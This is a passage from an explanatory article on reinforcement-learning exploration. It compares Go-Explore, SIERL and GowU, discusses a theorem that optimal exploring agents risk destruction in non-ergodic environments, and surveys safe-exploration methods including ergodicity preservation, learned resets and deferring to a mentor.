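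The archive weakens the first premise by letting the agent make its lucky moves one at a time instead of all in a single attempt. A purely random agent needs about 1,024 attempts to cross a ledge of ten cells. If it can restart from any cell it has reached, and picks among those cells at random, it needs about 110 attempts of one move each. If it always restarts from the furthest cell it has reached, it needs about 20.

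Go-Explore doesn't need value estimates to propagate back to the start during this search, so the second premise doesn't apply either. The archive also helps prevent lock-in, because finding the +0.2 behind Door A would not delete the cells on the ledge. A second phase trains a neural network to imitate the best routes under random conditions.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the original Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points without game-specific knowledge, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier methods based on novelty bonuses. With game-specific knowledge, including the character's position and the room number, it averaged 666,474 points, and its best run exceeded 18 million. The version with this knowledge also averaged 59,494 points in *Pitfall*, where no earlier method had scored above zero under comparable conditions.

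These improvements were large, but the search phase used a deterministic copy of the game that it could restore to a saved state at any time. The earlier methods had to play from the start and cope with random variation, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the archive alone.

### Search-based methods in 2026

#### Choosing a sub-goal on the frontier

*Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026) keeps the idea of returning to a frontier but removes the need to restore saved states. Its agent learns a policy that can aim for any given state. In each episode, the agent first heads for a sub-goal at the edge of the states it already knows, then continues towards the main goal.

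The method, called SIERL, gives a state with $N$ visits a familiarity of $N/(N+1)$ and multiplies these values along a route. Nine visits give a familiarity of 0.9, but ten such states in a row give only 0.35. A long route therefore counts as unfamiliar until the agent has practised all of it. When choosing sub-goals, the agent leaves out places it has mastered and favours those it has practised somewhat over those it has barely seen, which reduces derailment. It also prefers sub-goals that seem easy to reach and close to the main goal.

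Sotirchos and colleagues tested SIERL in five small grid worlds, with ten random seeds per method. Three of the worlds are hallways that require 2, 4 or 6 precise steps between one-way tiles. BugTrap has a concave wall that the agent must walk around, and FourRooms has four connected rooms. They compared SIERL with ordinary Q-learning, Q-learning with random goals, novelty bonuses, and hindsight experience replay, which treats states the agent reached as if they had been its goals.

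In the hallways, SIERL found the main goal and learned to reach it with every seed. It did about as well there as novelty bonuses and better than ordinary Q-learning or hindsight replay. In FourRooms, it did about as well as hindsight replay and worse than novelty bonuses, so the abstract's claim that SIERL outperforms the dominant baselines on the main goal is too strong. SIERL had a clearer advantage in reaching randomly chosen goals in the two larger rooms, where it beat every baseline.

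An agent that can reach many places is less likely to keep following one early preference. But SIERL relies on visit counts, so it does not yet apply to robots with continuous movements. Its results on small grids are also weak evidence of how it would perform in larger worlds.

#### Searching without training a policy

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* instead removes policy learning from the search. Its method, Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), runs many copies of the environment, called particles. Each particle mostly picks a random action and repeats it, typically for 3 to 20 steps.

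When a particle fails, for example by losing a life, GowU replaces it with a copy of the current winner. The winner is the surviving particle with the most reward, and ties go to the particle in the less familiar state, as measured by RND error. From time to time, all the particles in a group move to the winner's state. Several groups search in parallel, and a group moves to the overall winner's state if its own best reward is lower.

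GowU can also escape dead ends, or "doom" states. If every particle in a group fails, each one returns to a saved state from up to 20 generations earlier. This can take the group back to before a fall began, without the method having to learn where the dead end starts.

After the search, an agent learns a policy from the best routes. It first practises the end of a route, then starts from progressively earlier points. Each new starting point is close to a part the agent has already mastered, which reduces the problem of slow backward propagation.

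The table compares average scores in three Atari games. The last three columns show methods based on novelty or curiosity. The scores for BYOL-Hindsight are approximate.

| Game | GowU, search | GowU, final policy | Go-Explore | RND | MEME | BYOL-Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 98,249 | 196,312 | 43,791 | 8,152 | 9,429 | 14,517 |
| *Pitfall* | 54,440 | 101,972 | 6,945 | −3 | 7,821 | 16,211 |
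| *Venture* | 5,012 | 6,436 | 2,281 | 1,859 | 2,583 | 2,328 |

GowU did this with a 25 per cent chance that the game repeated the previous action, while Go-Explore's search used a deterministic game. The worst of ten final training runs scored well above every baseline. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, exploration failed when the experimenters removed the uncertainty measure, so copying survivors was not enough on its own.

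The method also solved four robot simulations from images. In AntMaze, the search first reached the goal after a median of 8.5 million frames, and the final policies succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts. In the other three tasks, opening a door, hammering a nail and moving a ball with a simulated hand, the final policies succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of attempts.

The comparison with the baselines is still uneven because their scores come from earlier publications, and not all of those methods could restore saved states as GowU can. The designers also specified what counted as failure for GowU. In *Pitfall*, they treated every penalty as fatal and switched off the timer during the search, which removes much of what discourages ordinary learners from exploring. For the simulated hand, they added a reward for first touching the object. Training the final policy took far more experience than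 the search did.

GowU's rule for choosing winners could recreate an exploration trap. Suppose Door A gave its +0.2 at the start of a very long one-way passage. The first particle to collect it would have the most reward, and the other groups would move there before they had crossed the ledge. Going back after a failure would help only briefly, because the overall winner would keep its reward and the groups would move into the passage again. The method assumes that further progress is possible from any living state that is not doomed, which would not be true in this passage.

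### When nothing resets

Every method so far assumes that the agent can try again after a mistake. A robot that drives into a crater may not be able to, so a mistake made while exploring can be permanent. An optimistic agent that must step off each cell of a ledge once to learn what happens will not survive its first fall.

Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming an ergodic environment, which here means that the agent can get from any state to any other with a suitable policy, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examined what happens without this assumption. Their agent has a single continuous lifetime, and their argument has three premises.

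1. **The agent must eventually act optimally in every computable environment.** As time goes on, the difference between the value of its policy and the best possible value from its current position must approach zero with probability 1. This is strong asymptotic optimality.
2. **The true environment contains no "heaven".** No course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to the maximum. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not nearly all the time.
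3. **Destruction remains possible.** A recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed course of action, followed for a limited number of steps, would destroy the agent with probability greater than some $p > 0$.

The first two premises imply that the agent must keep experimenting. Since its reward never stays near the maximum, it can never rule out that the dangerous course could be better. There is always a computable environment that fits everything the agent has seen so far and in which that course now leads to higher reward. If the agent stopped trying the dangerous course for good, it would fail to become optimal in that environment.

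The agent therefore tries the dangerous course infinitely often, unless the opportunity disappears. Its chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.001$, this bound is about 37 per cent after 1,000 tries and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. In the long run the agent is certain to be destroyed or to lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that can no longer do anything dangerous has lost much of its power to act.

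The theorem applies to any event, not just destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An agent in a permanent trap can still count as optimal, because the definition compares its policy only with what is possible from its current position.

#### How much the theorem rules out

The result does not limit how long the disaster can be delayed. An agent could experiment less and less often, so that the expected disaster lies far beyond any practical lifetime. The first premise is also extremely strong, because it requires success in environments whose rules may change at any time. The agent must therefore keep testing even a danger it has already tested a thousand times. In an environment with a fixed set of states and unchanging rules, it could eventually stop testing, although a single test may already have trapped it permanently.

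Epsilon-greedy agents don't meet the first premise, because they can miss patterns that appear more and more rarely. They still aren't safe. If a fall from the ledge were permanent, an agent that knew the way but explored with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would have less than a 2 per cent chance of surviving 20 crossings.

The most practical response is to drop the first premise, that the agent must be optimal everywhere. The agent can then decline some experiments, but it needs a reason from outside its own trial and error to treat certain actions as safe before trying them.

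### Exploring without permanent mistakes

#### Staying where return is possible

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) requires the agent to preserve ergodicity, meaning its ability to return, rather than assuming that the environment guarantees it. Finding the best exploration policy under this rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restrict the agent to a smaller set of policies guaranteed to be safe, which is efficient but may exclude the best safe policy. The agent can still use novelty bonuses within these limits, and in tests that included simulated Martian terrain it explored better than classical methods.

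To apply the rule, the agent needs to know enough about the terrain to judge, before it moves, whether it can get back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses measurements at visited places to estimate the safety of nearby ones. Its experiments included a simulated rover in an area of 120 by 70 metres that contained a crater.

A rover that checked only whether the next states were safe soon reached a place with no safe route to its next target. One that checked only for a way back wrongly classified everywhere as reachable. The full method explored more than 80 per cent of the area that the rover could reach safely, without trying to enter the crater. The method works only if safety changes smoothly enough across the terrain for nearby measurements to be informative, which would not be true of a hidden hole in flat ground.

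#### Transferring experience by analogy

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter proposed in 2020 that an agent could use analogies between places, even ones that are far apart. If a robot has learned how its wheels behave on one gravel slope, it can predict how they will behave on a similar slope elsewhere and plan a safe route without testing every step. Their safety guarantee requires a set of actions already known to be safe and a reliable measure of how similar two situations are. If the robot mistakes ice for wet stone, it may wrongly judge a route to be safe and have an accident.

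A good analogy would be very useful on the ledge behind Door B. If the agent knew that the same action moves it forward in every cell, it would only need to learn the safe move once, in a harmless place with the same controls. But no analogy can help with a danger that resembles nothing the agent knows.

#### Learning to reset

An agent can also learn to undo its own actions, so that no person has to put it back at the start. It trains one policy for the task and another for returning. Sotirchos and colleagues describe one such method, RISC, which switches between the two policies based on how confident the agent is of reaching its current goal.

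Learned resets require that the agent can undo its moves and that its return policy works before the agent relies on it. A robot that pushes a cup around a table can learn to push it back, but if the cup falls off and breaks, more practice won't help. The method saves human labour when the environment is reversible, but it does little to prevent permanent damage when it isn't. A designer can have the agent turn back when its return policy looks unreliable, but the agent learns where that policy fails partly by failing to return.

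#### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose that the agent leave exploration to a mentor, such as a person who can take over its controls. Their agent, Mentee, estimates how much it would learn from letting the mentor act for periods of various lengths. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it follows the policy that looks best given what it knows.

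Mentee provably performs at least as well as its mentor eventually, and the probability that it hands control to the mentor approaches zero. In a simple environment with permanent traps and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

The guarantee depends on how well the mentor performs. If a mentor in the three-door world always chose Door C, Mentee would eventually earn at least about 0.90, but it might never discover the 0.96 behind Door B. If the mentor always chose Door A, the guarantee would be only 0.19. Mentee could then stay in the kind of exploration trap that the other methods try to escape, because the mentor would never provide the experience needed to correct Mentee's preference.
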